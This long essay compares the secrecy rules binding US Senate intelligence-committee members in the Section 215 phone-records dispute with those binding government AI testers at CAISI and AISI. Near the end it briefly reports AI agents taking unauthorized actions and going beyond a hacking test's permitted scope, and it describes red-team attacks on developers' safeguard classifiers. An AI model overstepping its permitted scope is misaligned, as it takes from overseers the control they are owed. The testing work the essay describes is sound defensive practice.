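# Secrecy obligations that stop overseers from warning the public: US senators and government AI testers

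## How senators and government AI testers get confidential access, and what binds them

Overseers are people or bodies given confidential access to an agency or a company so that they can check on it. Examples include a senator on an intelligence committee and a government laboratory that tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. Both get access on condition that they keep what they learn secret, because an intelligence agency or a company would otherwise show outsiders very little. As a result, an overseer who finds something alarming cannot tell the people it affects. The term "secrecy obligation" covers any rule with this effect, from the classification of a document to a clause in a contract.

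As members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, Democrats Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado began warning the public in 2011 about surveillance that they were not free to describe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both created later, examine AI models under agreements with the companies that build them. Unlike senators, who have elected seats and votes, these testers are public employees working on a company's unreleased product, and the company can decline to give them the next one.

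### The Senate Intelligence Committee

The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, through S. Res. 400, to oversee the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the other US intelligence services. The committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* reproduce the resolution, which provides for up to fifteen voting members, with two each from the committees on appropriations, armed services, foreign relations and the judiciary, and the rest from the Senate at large. The resolution urges the agencies to keep the committee informed of their activities, including significant planned ones, and to report any violations of law. That request has no legal force by itself, but the committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a 1991 statute requires the executive branch to keep both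 chambers' intelligence committees informed.

Classified briefings take place in closed session. Staff store classified papers in a secure suite with a police officer at the entrance, and anyone who takes a paper out on committee business must return it by that night. Members always have access to everything the committee receives. To see classified information, staff must hold a security clearance and need that information for their work. Outsiders who attend a closed meeting may have to leave their notes behind.

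Senators get access to classified information because of their office, and they swear no oath of secrecy. Members of the House of Representatives do swear one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), and Senate aides with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements. For some covert operations, the executive branch may brief only the "Gang of Eight" instead of the full intelligence committees: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Wyden and Udall were not in this group.

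### Classification and the surveillance laws

Classification is the executive branch's system for restricting information whose release could harm national security. The agency that produces the information picks one of three levels based on the harm a leak could do: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Lifting the restriction requires declassification, the executive branch's formal decision to make the information public. An intelligence agency can therefore keep a senator from describing the agency's own conduct, unless someone higher in the executive branch overrules it or the Senate uses its own powers.

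Two surveillance laws and one court come up repeatedly in what Wyden and Udall did.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government obtain court orders for business records relevant to terrorism and espionage investigations. The government secretly interpreted it as allowing the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, including those of people under no suspicion. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. The program became public in June 2013 and ended in November 2015.

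Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in force since 2008, targets foreigners abroad with the help of US communications companies. It also collects the messages of Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. Senators asked the director of national intelligence in July 2012 how many Americans had their messages collected this way, and Senator Ron Wyden was still asking in March 2017, according to the timeline in his office's *Secret Law*.

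The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, reviews US intelligence surveillance in secret. It normally hears only the government's side, and many of its opinions are classified. Some of its opinions on the phone records program became public only in September 2013, after the press had exposed the program.

Wyden and Udall used the term "secret law" for a court's or agency's classified interpretation of a public statute. Wyden accepts that intelligence agencies must run operations in secret, but he objects to secrecy about what the law permits, because a citizen can read an entire statute and still not know how the government interprets it. The secrecy also constrained the two senators as legislators, since they could debate the text of Section 215 in public but could not mention the interpretation that made the debate important.

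### CAISI, AISI and pre-deployment testing

An AI model is the trained software underneath a product such as a chatbot. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The British and American governments announced bodies to do this in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

The British body began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four likely subjects for its early evaluations: how far a model could help people do harm, for instance with cyberattacks or biological weapons; its effects on society, such as persuasion and bias; how well its safeguards stand up to attack; and abilities that might let it slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or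 copying itself. Under the same paper, the institute would not regulate, declare any model safe or bear responsibility for release decisions, so it has no power to stop a launch even if a test result is frightening.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, a date that comes from a wiki, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). CAISI remains the more familiar name. ABC News' *Staff at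 the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the center versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Specialists from other parts of government may take part. In 2025 CAISI and AISI examined systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for security flaws, and both companies made improvements as a result. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) points to the companies' blog posts describing those improvements.

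Testers have secrets of their own to keep, apart from anything a developer or an intelligence agency asks of them. Scale AI, a company, worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale withholds the test data because models score higher on tests that have circulated widely, which makes the scores less meaningful.

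NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, and AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 didn't change this. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance clearance for AI models. The testers' access is therefore less assured than the Senate committee's, because the law requires intelligence agencies to brief the committee but doesn't require developers to send models to CAISI.

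The June order did, however, bring more AI testing under classification. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already supported tests in classified settings. The order added a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The threshold is classified. Developers who join are to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House had finalized the testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September,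 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Government employees who test models in this program work under the same classification system that stopped Wyden and Udall from speaking, and they work with the agency that ran the phone records program.

### Where secrecy obligations come from, and who can lift them

Most people who see classified information must first get a clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement. An employee who breaks the agreement can lose the clearance and the job, and may face prosecution. Only the executive branch can declassify information, so a cleared aide or tester who wants to speak about it publicly has to persuade the government to release it. But the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings, so senators speaking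 there are restrained mostly by the Senate itself.

The Senate's written rules are strict. Rule 9.7 of the intelligence committee forbids members to disclose classified material "in whole or in part or by way of summary", and it also covers unclassified papers that the committee treats as sensitive. Members may not tell the public what they know, but they may share it with other senators, the House intelligence committee and executive branch officials, provided that the recipients have the right access and need the information for official work. If the Senate's ethics committee finds a significant breach, it can recommend censure, removal from the committee or expulsion from the Senate.

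The same resolution that created the committee lets the Senate release the information without the executive branch's consent. Under section 8, the committee must vote on disclosure within five days if any member asks. If a majority finds that publication would serve the public interest but the executive branch wants the material kept secret, the committee notifies the Senate's leaders and the President. It may publish five days later unless the President personally objects in writing and certifies that the threat to the nation outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The question can then go to the full Senate, which deliberates in closed session, votes in the open and can order publication over the objection.

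One senator can therefore force a vote but cannot win it alone, and Wyden and Udall had only two of the committee's fifteen votes. The news site Common Dreams (2013) relayed a report by the McClatchy newspapers that the committee could have used section 8 to make matters such as the NSA's programs public. Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, found that the full Senate had apparently never voted to release anything under that section, and suggested that the elaborate procedure might be part of the reason.

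Statutes that protect trade secrets matter more to AI testers. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information they learn in their work, unless another law authorizes it. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The company that owns the secret can lift the obligation by agreeing to publication, and Congress can lift it by passing a law. The Act plainly covers a model's design. It less obviously covers a test result, such as a finding that a model gives good advice on making a nerve agent, but a cautious tester may not want to risk disclosing one.

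Contract terms come from the agreement that gives a tester access to the model. They can protect a developer's information whether or not it is a trade secret, and they can give the developer a say over what the tester publishes. Only the developer can waive these terms, unless the contract sets out exceptions. Developer consent means a developer's agreement to publication, whether a contract requires it or testers seek it as a matter of practice.

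Several obligations can cover the same finding, and being released from one does not release a person from the others. Suppose a government tester working in a classified setting learns that an unreleased model can break into power grids. The developer might agree to publication while the result stays classified, or the government might declassify it while the contract still lets the developer veto publication. The tester has no equivalent of the section 8 vote and needs permission from the developer, the government, or both.

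### Four views of what an overseer should do

People disagree about what an overseer should do once alarmed. Some think the overseer should keep the secret and raise the concern with officials and legislators who have the right to hear it. Wyden and Udall went further and issued coded warnings, which are public statements that something is wrong from people who may not say what it is. Others argue that the overseer should disclose the secret if the danger or wrongdoing is serious enough. The personal risk of doing so depends on who speaks. A senator can invoke the Speech or Debate Clause, while an employee has to hope that the report counts as a protected disclosure, which the law shields them from being punished for making. Still others think the overseer should settle the right to publish before access begins, while they can still refuse the terms.

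## The case for keeping findings confidential and using official channels

Those who want an alarmed overseer to keep quiet in public still expect the overseer to take the concern to people who may lawfully hear it and have the power to act on it. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, made this argument to Wyden and Udall in 2011. She and Wyden agreed on most intelligence matters, and their disagreement here was mainly about where to raise the concern.

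### Feinstein and the closed hearing

In May 2011, as Congress was about to renew Section 215, Wyden offered an amendment that would have required the Attorney General to explain the legal basis for intelligence collection under the PATRIOT Act, as Aftergood reported in *Sen. Wyden Decries “Secret Law” on PATRIOT Act* (2011). Feinstein met Wyden, Udall and two other senators on the evening of 25 May. The next day they set out their agreement on the Senate floor, in an exchange the Congressional Record printed as *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011).

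Feinstein granted that the two senators had raised "a serious and important point". But she said that oversight of the sixteen intelligence agencies was her committee's job and that "the place to do it is in the Intelligence Committee itself". She promised a hearing with the agencies, senior policymakers and the Justice Department soon after the Memorial Day break. The committee would finish its hearings before it took up the next intelligence authorization bill, so that members could use that bill to propose changes to the law. She would not commit to any amendment in advance. She wanted the agencies to answer the senators' specific complaints first, and the decision to take account of the country's safety as well as civil liberties.

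Behind closed doors, both sides could discuss the program itself. In an open debate, the other senators would have had to vote on a complaint without hearing its substance, and the agencies could not have defended themselves without revealing the program.

Wyden accepted the plan and withdrew the amendment "for the time being". He also had a fallback, because Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had said he would try to arrange a vote on another bill before 30 September if the hearings did not settle the matter.

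Marcy Wheeler, a national security blogger, criticized Feinstein's plan in emptywheel's *DiFi's Secret Law* as an attempt to fix a secret law in a secret committee. She suspected that the two senators' real leverage was their threat to return to the Senate floor. She also guessed that Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who was at the evening meeting but did not sit on the intelligence committee, had worked out the problem for himself and so might have been free to discuss it openly. If she was right, Feinstein's closed process worked partly because senators could still raise the matter in public. The hearings did not make the interpretation public, and it stayed secret until the press exposed the phone records program in June 2013.

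### The Justice Department's answer on secret law

Feinstein's position assumes that closed oversight lets legislators learn what the agencies are doing and correct it. The best evidence for this is a Top Secret paper, since released, that the Department of Justice (2011) sent to both intelligence committees on 2 February 2011. It plainly described the phone records program, in which court orders covered records of "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies" concerned, including calls made entirely within the United States.

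The department wanted every member of Congress to be able to read the document before voting on Section 215, and it had supplied a similar paper in December 2009. Senators could read the document only in a secure room at the committee's offices, during a limited period and with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away. Executive branch officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions.

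The paper also described faults that officials found, reported and repaired without any public warning. In 2009, reviews by the Justice Department and the NSA found that the bulk collection programs had broken the FISA court's rules through technical faults and human error. The government reported the problems to the court, which restricted parts of the phone records program until it was satisfied with the repairs. The committees also received detailed reports. This account comes from the department itself, which said that nobody had found intentional violations or bad faith.

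Wyden and Udall objected to the rule itself, the government's view that Section 215 permitted bulk collection. An internal audit can catch an agency breaking its rules, but it is poorly suited to a complaint that the rules are wrong, especially when the officials who wrote the rules also receive the complaint.

The two senators took that complaint to Attorney General Eric Holder in a letter of 21 September 2011, which PolitiFact reprinted, warning that the public was being misled about the government's authority. Ronald Weich, the assistant attorney general who had signed the February letters to the committees, replied in October that the agencies were conducting "court-authorized intelligence activities pursuant to a public statute", with the knowledge of Congress and oversight by inspectors general and the department's own lawyers. He pointed out that Congress had known in detail about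 the classified uses of Section 215 and had renewed it in May by overwhelming margins, according to KPBS's *In Letter To Senators, DoJ Explains How Secret Court Works* (2013).

Weich conceded that the court's opinions were classified. His letter, quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ* (2011), explains that the opinions discuss particular intelligence activities, and that publishing them would reveal those activities and make them less effective. Since the public could not be told, Congress had set up the intelligence committees to oversee such activities on the public's behalf. On this view, the public has access to secret programs through the committees, and a member who goes around them damages the arrangement that gives Congress access to those programs.

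Techdirt, a technology blog, answered with Wyden's distinction between secret operations and secret law, which had been disputed for some years. Bradford Berenson (2008), a lawyer who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, told a Senate committee that legal analysis has no special claim to be made public. If anything, he argued, the law has traditionally protected a lawyer's confidential advice more than most other information. Senator Russ Feingold argued the opposite in the Los Angeles Times' *Government in secret*, saying that when a court or the executive branch adopts a binding interpretation, that interpretation is part of the law and the public is entitled to read it.

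Berenson's argument is stronger than Feingold's for advice that a government is still weighing, but weaker for the reading of Section 215, which courts had adopted and the NSA was acting on every day. In practice, though, a legal opinion can be hard to separate from the facts it deals with. Saying "the law allows us to collect nearly everyone's phone records", for example, reveals the program.

Weich's letter illustrates the drawback of leaving the matter there. He argued that Section 215 was a modest power by comparing it with a grand jury subpoena, which a prosecutor can issue without asking a judge. The comparison was fair on the legal standard, since Section 215 did require a court's approval. He noted that the "factual context" might differ from an ordinary criminal case. Readers of the February paper knew how large the difference was, but the public had no way to find out.

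### Who decides what the public may know

A senator who reveals a secret alone sets aside the judgment of many other people. Several FISA court judges had approved the bulk collection, an elected President's administration ran it, the committees had received briefings on it, and Congress had renewed the law. One member might be right and all of these people wrong, but that member does not run the operation, may misjudge the harm, and cannot take the information back after publishing it. Senate rules also let a dissenter seek a vote on disclosure, which is a lawful way to ask colleagues to change their minds.

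This argument is weakest on how much the majority knew. As Techdirt pointed out, Wyden had told the Senate that most members of Congress had no idea how the department was interpreting the law. The department could answer that it had offered them a paper to read. Both statements can be true, because a busy senator who had only a limited time to visit a guarded room, and could not take notes away, may well have voted without going. Voters also could not hold the majority to account for its choice, because they did not know it had made one.

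The executive branch also had a stake in the dispute over secrecy, since it ran the Patriot Act program, classified the interpretation that authorized it, and set the terms on which legislators could read about it. In early 2012 a Justice Department official told a judge that disclosing anything about the program could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Senators Wyden and Udall, who had seen the classified material, wrote back that the operation was less crucial than officials had maintained, according to The Tech's *Senators issue warning about use of the Patriot Act* (2012). Outsiders could not tell who was right. Existing law gives the executive "enormous discretion" to keep law secret, as the *Georgetown Law Journal*'s *Secret Law* (2018) put it, and the courts have in effect accepted the practice.

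Official requests sometimes get information out. In July 2012, according to a timeline kept by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed to declassify a statement that Wyden wanted to make public. The statement was that the FISA court had at least once found some collection under the 2008 surveillance law unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The public learned something important without anyone breaking a rule, though the statement was only one sentence long and officials had to agree to release it.

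### Three reasons for confidentiality in AI testing

Government AI testers have nothing like the Senate's standing, so the argument for their silence has to rest on three other grounds: testers want to keep their access, findings may contain trade secrets, and published details may help attackers. Each ground supports withholding different information for a different length of time.

A developer that dislikes what testers publish can refuse them access to its next model. The testers would then lose the chance to have that model's safeguards changed before release. A public warning about one model may therefore prevent them from finding a worse problem in the next one.

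Government testers do risk losing access to models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted cybersecurity and biology users, before its release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), citing the Financial Times. It was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Weeks before, AISI had published an account of hacking tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. Ticong reported no evidence that the refusal was punishment for this, and the British government said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

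Another possible explanation was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Later that month it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

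Even if AISI had published nothing all year, a decision in Washington could still have cut off its access to models. Confidentiality therefore protects testers' access less than its supporters assume. Developers would also lose something by shutting testers out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits outside analysis with catching problems that the company might miss and with building trust in its products.

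The greater problem with the access argument is that it can justify hiding anything that would annoy a developer, including the fact that a model is dangerous. Testers will also always want access to the next model, so a tester who fully accepted the argument would never publish an unwelcome finding.

Good testing requires developers to show outsiders their trade secrets. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the step-by-step reasoning of the AI systems that monitor its products for misuse. A company that expected testers to publish such details would show them much less. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect both sides, because evaluators also need to keep their test questions private.

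This justifies little more than silence about how a product works, for as long as the information has commercial value. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in its published approach to evaluations that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it aimed to publish a selection of results without proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) described the results it released in May 2024 for five leading models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. The results covered the models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology and the strength of their safeguards, but did not disclose whose models they were.

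The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since gone further by publishing combined results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests going back to November 2023, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Testers can therefore protect a method without hiding that a danger exists. But a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a particular product cannot tell from colour names and averages which one to worry about.

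**Help to attackers.** If a tester publishes a way around a model's safeguards, anyone can use it. This is the strongest of the three reasons while the flaw remains unfixed, because publication endangers the same people the warning is meant to protect. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended AISI's work with developers by telling Computer Weekly that the point was to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use.

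The justification for keeping a flaw confidential mostly ends once the developer repairs it. But testers may have to withhold some details of dangerous capabilities permanently, because instructions for making a weapon do not become safe to publish over time. The AI Security Institute has said that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

A tester can usually report that a problem exists without explaining how to exploit it, but sometimes the warning itself tells attackers where to look. "This model can help someone build a biological weapon" contains no instructions, but it may lead people who want to build one to that model. If the developer has already released the weights (the files needed to run a copy), it cannot recall them. A delay is easy to defend in such a case, though the tester should still be able to say what would end it.

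### What CAISI and AISI got fixed in 2025

The best evidence that confidential work gets results comes from the two institutes' tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems, which both companies described on 12 September 2025.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and kept testing it after its release in July. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but they later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

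AISI tested the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to do harm with biology. Its testers began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. They would attack a prototype, the company would strengthen it, and they would attack it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering changes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of the systems that detect misuse. By the end, developing a method that defeated the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been caught and banned. According to OpenAI, AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

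US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of these. One attack was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that attack alone. The company did not say how many flaws the institutes found or how long each repair took.

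These results are substantial, and it is hard to see how a public warning could have worked faster than one business day. The testers could also find more because Anthropic trusted them with unprotected versions of its models, documents on known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. At critical times, the teams were in touch every day.

The public heard about all this from the companies. The AI Security Institute's own notice, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the two blog posts for details. NIST's notice, which followed on 25 September, did the same. Neither institute disputed the companies' accounts, and both welcomed the work. But outsiders know only about the flaws that the developers chose to describe. If a company declined to act on a finding, its blog post about successful cooperation probably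 would not mention it.

The cases were also easy to settle quietly because OpenAI and the testers agreed on what counted as a failure. OpenAI did not want strangers to be able to take over a customer's session. In the biology work, testers looked for breaches of OpenAI's own misuse policies, so the two sides had agreed on the standard beforehand. The same was true of a more recent case. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test that began on 25 July. OpenAI published an account that month and promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents.

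Things are different when a tester and a developer disagree about whether there is a problem. Suppose AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release with any safeguards then available. Delaying the release might cost the company a great deal of money, and the company might honestly think the testers were wrong. AISI has no power to impose a delay, so the developer could still launch the model on schedule.

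## The case for warning without revealing: Wyden and Udall, 2011 to 2013

Official channels are of little further use once officials have heard a complaint and rejected it, and Wyden was close to that point before the PATRIOT Act debate of May 2011. According to his office's timeline, he asked a declassification board in July 2008 to review important FISA court opinions for release. In June 2009 he and Senators Russ Feingold and Richard Durbin sent Attorney General Eric Holder a classified letter, and that November they publicly asked him to declassify key facts about Section 215. The Justice Department and the intelligence director's office had promised in August 2009 to set up a regular process for releasing significant opinions, but two and a half years later they had released none.

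A coded warning adds outside pressure, which may lead officials to release information they withheld when asked privately. But the warning may be too vague for anyone to act on, or so precise that it reveals the secret. Wyden and Udall tried several versions between 2011 and 2013, and a careful reader could learn much more from some than from others.

### The May 2011 debate

Three PATRIOT Act powers, including Section 215, were about to expire, and the Senate was considering extending them unchanged for four years. On 24 May Udall told the Senate that his concerns had grown since the intelligence committee briefed him on how the government interpreted and used these powers. He said Section 215 let the government make businesses hand over "information on all their customers", with or without a link to terrorism. He presented this as a complaint about the law's public text, so he revealed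 nothing classified, although it very nearly described the phone records program.

Wyden spoke next and predicted three times in a few sentences that the secret interpretation would come out, according to the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011). He said he could not reveal the interpretation because Senate rules did not let senators discuss on the floor what they had learned in intelligence committee briefings, which were available to any senator.

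The two senators' amendment gave the Attorney General 60 days to publish the legal basis for certain intelligence activities in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but barred him from describing any particular program. The text printed in the Congressional Record identified the activities by referring to a secret report that the intelligence committees had received on 2 February 2011, and linked that report to the expiring powers. A reader could therefore learn that the report existed, when it arrived, and which part of the law it concerned. One commenter on emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011) noticed the demand for publication. Senators who only wanted to read a legal opinion would have asked for a copy, so these two had presumably read it already and wanted everyone else to see it.

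It is doubtful that the Attorney General could have complied without exposing the program, since the legal reasoning gave it away.

On 26 May Wyden gave his best-known warning. When Americans learned how the government had interpreted the PATRIOT Act, he said, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", and they would ask their senators why they had not known before voting. In the prepared text, Wyden (2011), in *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made*, went through four earlier secrets that the public had eventually discovered:

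- the CIA's files on more than 10,000 American citizens, which a newspaper exposed in 1974
- Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA and its predecessor read telegrams entering and leaving the United States for 30 years
- the Reagan administration's sale of arms to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua
- the warrantless wiretapping that began after the attacks of September 2001

Wyden said he was not claiming that any of these was still going on. He had chosen them to show how people react when they find the government acting outside the law as they understand it. Three of the four involved spying on Americans, and SHAMROCK, whose analysts sometimes reviewed 150,000 telegrams a month, closely resembled the secret he was keeping. Listeners could have taken the list as a hint about the kind of activity he had in mind, but his disclaimer meant they could only guess.

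By then the senators had agreed to withdraw their amendment in return for Feinstein's promise of closed hearings. The Senate passed the extension the same day by 72 votes to 23, and the House by 250 to 153, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2011). The extension kept Section 215 in force until 1 June 2015.

The margin shows how little a coded warning helps a legislator who has nothing else to go on. A senator persuaded by the speech alone would have had to vote against counterterrorism powers on the word of two colleagues who could not say what was wrong. Other senators could read the classified paper, as Wyden had urged them to do with an earlier version in March 2010, but voters could not.

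### What outsiders worked out

The senators named the statute without revealing the practice, which gave specialists useful clues. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, guessed the practice correctly within a day of the vote. *Patriot Act Extension* (White, 2011) reports his reasoning. In the previous year, the FBI had issued about 25,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, while the government had used Section 215 fewer than 100 times. Yet Udall seemed more worried about Section 215, which suggested to Bankston that each use might cover an enormous number of people. He guessed that the practice was "collection of masses of phone records for some sort of data mining".

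Two days earlier, the national security blogger Marcy Wheeler had come close to the truth by studying another of the senators' amendments, which would have required records to be linked to a suspect as well as relevant to an investigation. In emptywheel (2011), Wheeler pointed out that this change would make Section 215 useless for bulk collection, so the senators probably wanted to stop bulk collection. She thought the database might hold the locations of everyone's cell phones.

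Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also settled on location tracking. He got there by elimination in an essay that week, reprinted as *2011 CATO Article Nails The Stipulations For NSA Data Tracking* (Sanchez, 2013). The senators' secret concerned one of the three expiring powers. The government had never used the power to monitor a suspect who belonged to no group. Of the other two, Udall kept returning to Section 215. Durbin had complained in 2009 about a "sensitive collection program" that would suffer if the law required a link to suspects. The FISA court had modified 42 of the 96 orders made under Section 215 in 2010, which suggested that many of the requests were very broad. Udall had also spoken of a cell phone company's records rather than one customer's.

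All of this pointed toward the truth. But Wyden had recently introduced a bill to restrict location tracking, and Sanchez took the bill as another clue. That led him to the wrong answer, so the headline on the reprint gives him too much credit. Clapper told the senators in July 2013 that the NSA was not receiving cell phone location data under the program and had no current plans to do so.

So a careful reader in 2011 could identify the statute, suspect collection on a huge scale, and reasonably guess that phone companies were involved. ACLU's *New Patriot Act Controversy* (2011) quotes Udall, who added in June, after a classified briefing, that "innocent Americans are getting swept up in this". The reader could not learn that the program covered nearly all calls, how the FISA court had justified it, or that the NSA had broken the court's rules in running it. The reader also could not tell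 whether Bankston or Sanchez was right. Bankston called such guesses "beside the point", because people should not have to guess what a law allows.

If this lawyer could infer bulk collection from two speeches and some published statistics, a foreign intelligence service could too. The Justice Department feared that publishing the legal interpretation would expose the operation, and a coded warning carries some of the same risk. But the risk here was modest, since much of the inference rested on statistics that were already public, and the well-informed outsiders disagreed.

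### Two letters to the Attorney General

In July 2011 Matthew Olsen, the NSA's general counsel, appeared before the intelligence committee as the nominee for another post. Wyden asked him whether important parts of surveillance law were subject to secret legal interpretations. Olsen said yes, and indicated that some of them were in the FISA court's proceedings. The senators could now cite an official's public confirmation that secret interpretations existed.

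They did so in their letter to Holder of 21 September 2011, which challenged two public statements by Justice Department officials. The officials had repeatedly compared Section 215 with a grand jury subpoena, which the senators called "highly misleading" because the government interpreted the two powers differently. A department spokesman had also denied that Section 215 was a secret law or rested on the department's secret legal opinions. The senators cited Olsen's testimony in response. *In Context* (Holan, 2013) reprints the full letter.

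The senators could tell the public that an official statement was wrong without saying what was true. Someone who trusted them could conclude that Section 215 reached further than a prosecutor's ordinary subpoena for records. Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* took the letter to mean that a secret court ruling let the government spy on a great many people under a law that seemed to say otherwise. This reading was correct but incomplete. Officials tried to play down such concerns by saying that the court and the intelligence committees knew about the program, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted by Truthout. The officials' formal reply in October defended the subpoena comparison.

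The second letter, of 15 March 2012, revealed more. The *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see how the government interpreted Section 215. The department had asked a judge to dismiss both cases, and in doing so had referred to an "intelligence collection operation". The senators wrote that they had initially believed officials' claims about the operation's importance but had become increasingly skeptical of its value. They promised to explain why in classified correspondence.

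Wyden and Udall also explained why so few legislators had objected. The executive branch had given Congress the relevant documents, but had classified them so highly that most members had no staff cleared to read them. The senators could therefore "state with confidence" that most of their colleagues did not know what the documents contained. They also rejected the argument that secrecy kept adversaries guessing, because it would justify hiding every surveillance law. Congress could have used it in 1978, for instance, to keep FISA secret from the KGB.

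A press report reprinted by Truthout concluded from the letter and the court filing that the government used Section 215 both to make ordinary requests for specific records, much as a prosecutor would, and to run a separate classified collection program. The report was correct, and it appeared more than a year before the leak. But readers still did not know what the program collected and could not judge the senators' doubts about its value, so they could only choose whether to believe the two senators or the Justice Department.

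### Declassifying one sentence at a time

Wyden next tried writing out what he wanted to say in public and asking the executive branch to clear it. In June 2012 he asked permission to say that the government had sometimes "circumvented the spirit of the law" in carrying out Section 702, and that the FISA court had reached the same conclusion at least once. On 20 July the intelligence director's office cleared both statements, along with a sentence about a breach of the Fourth Amendment.

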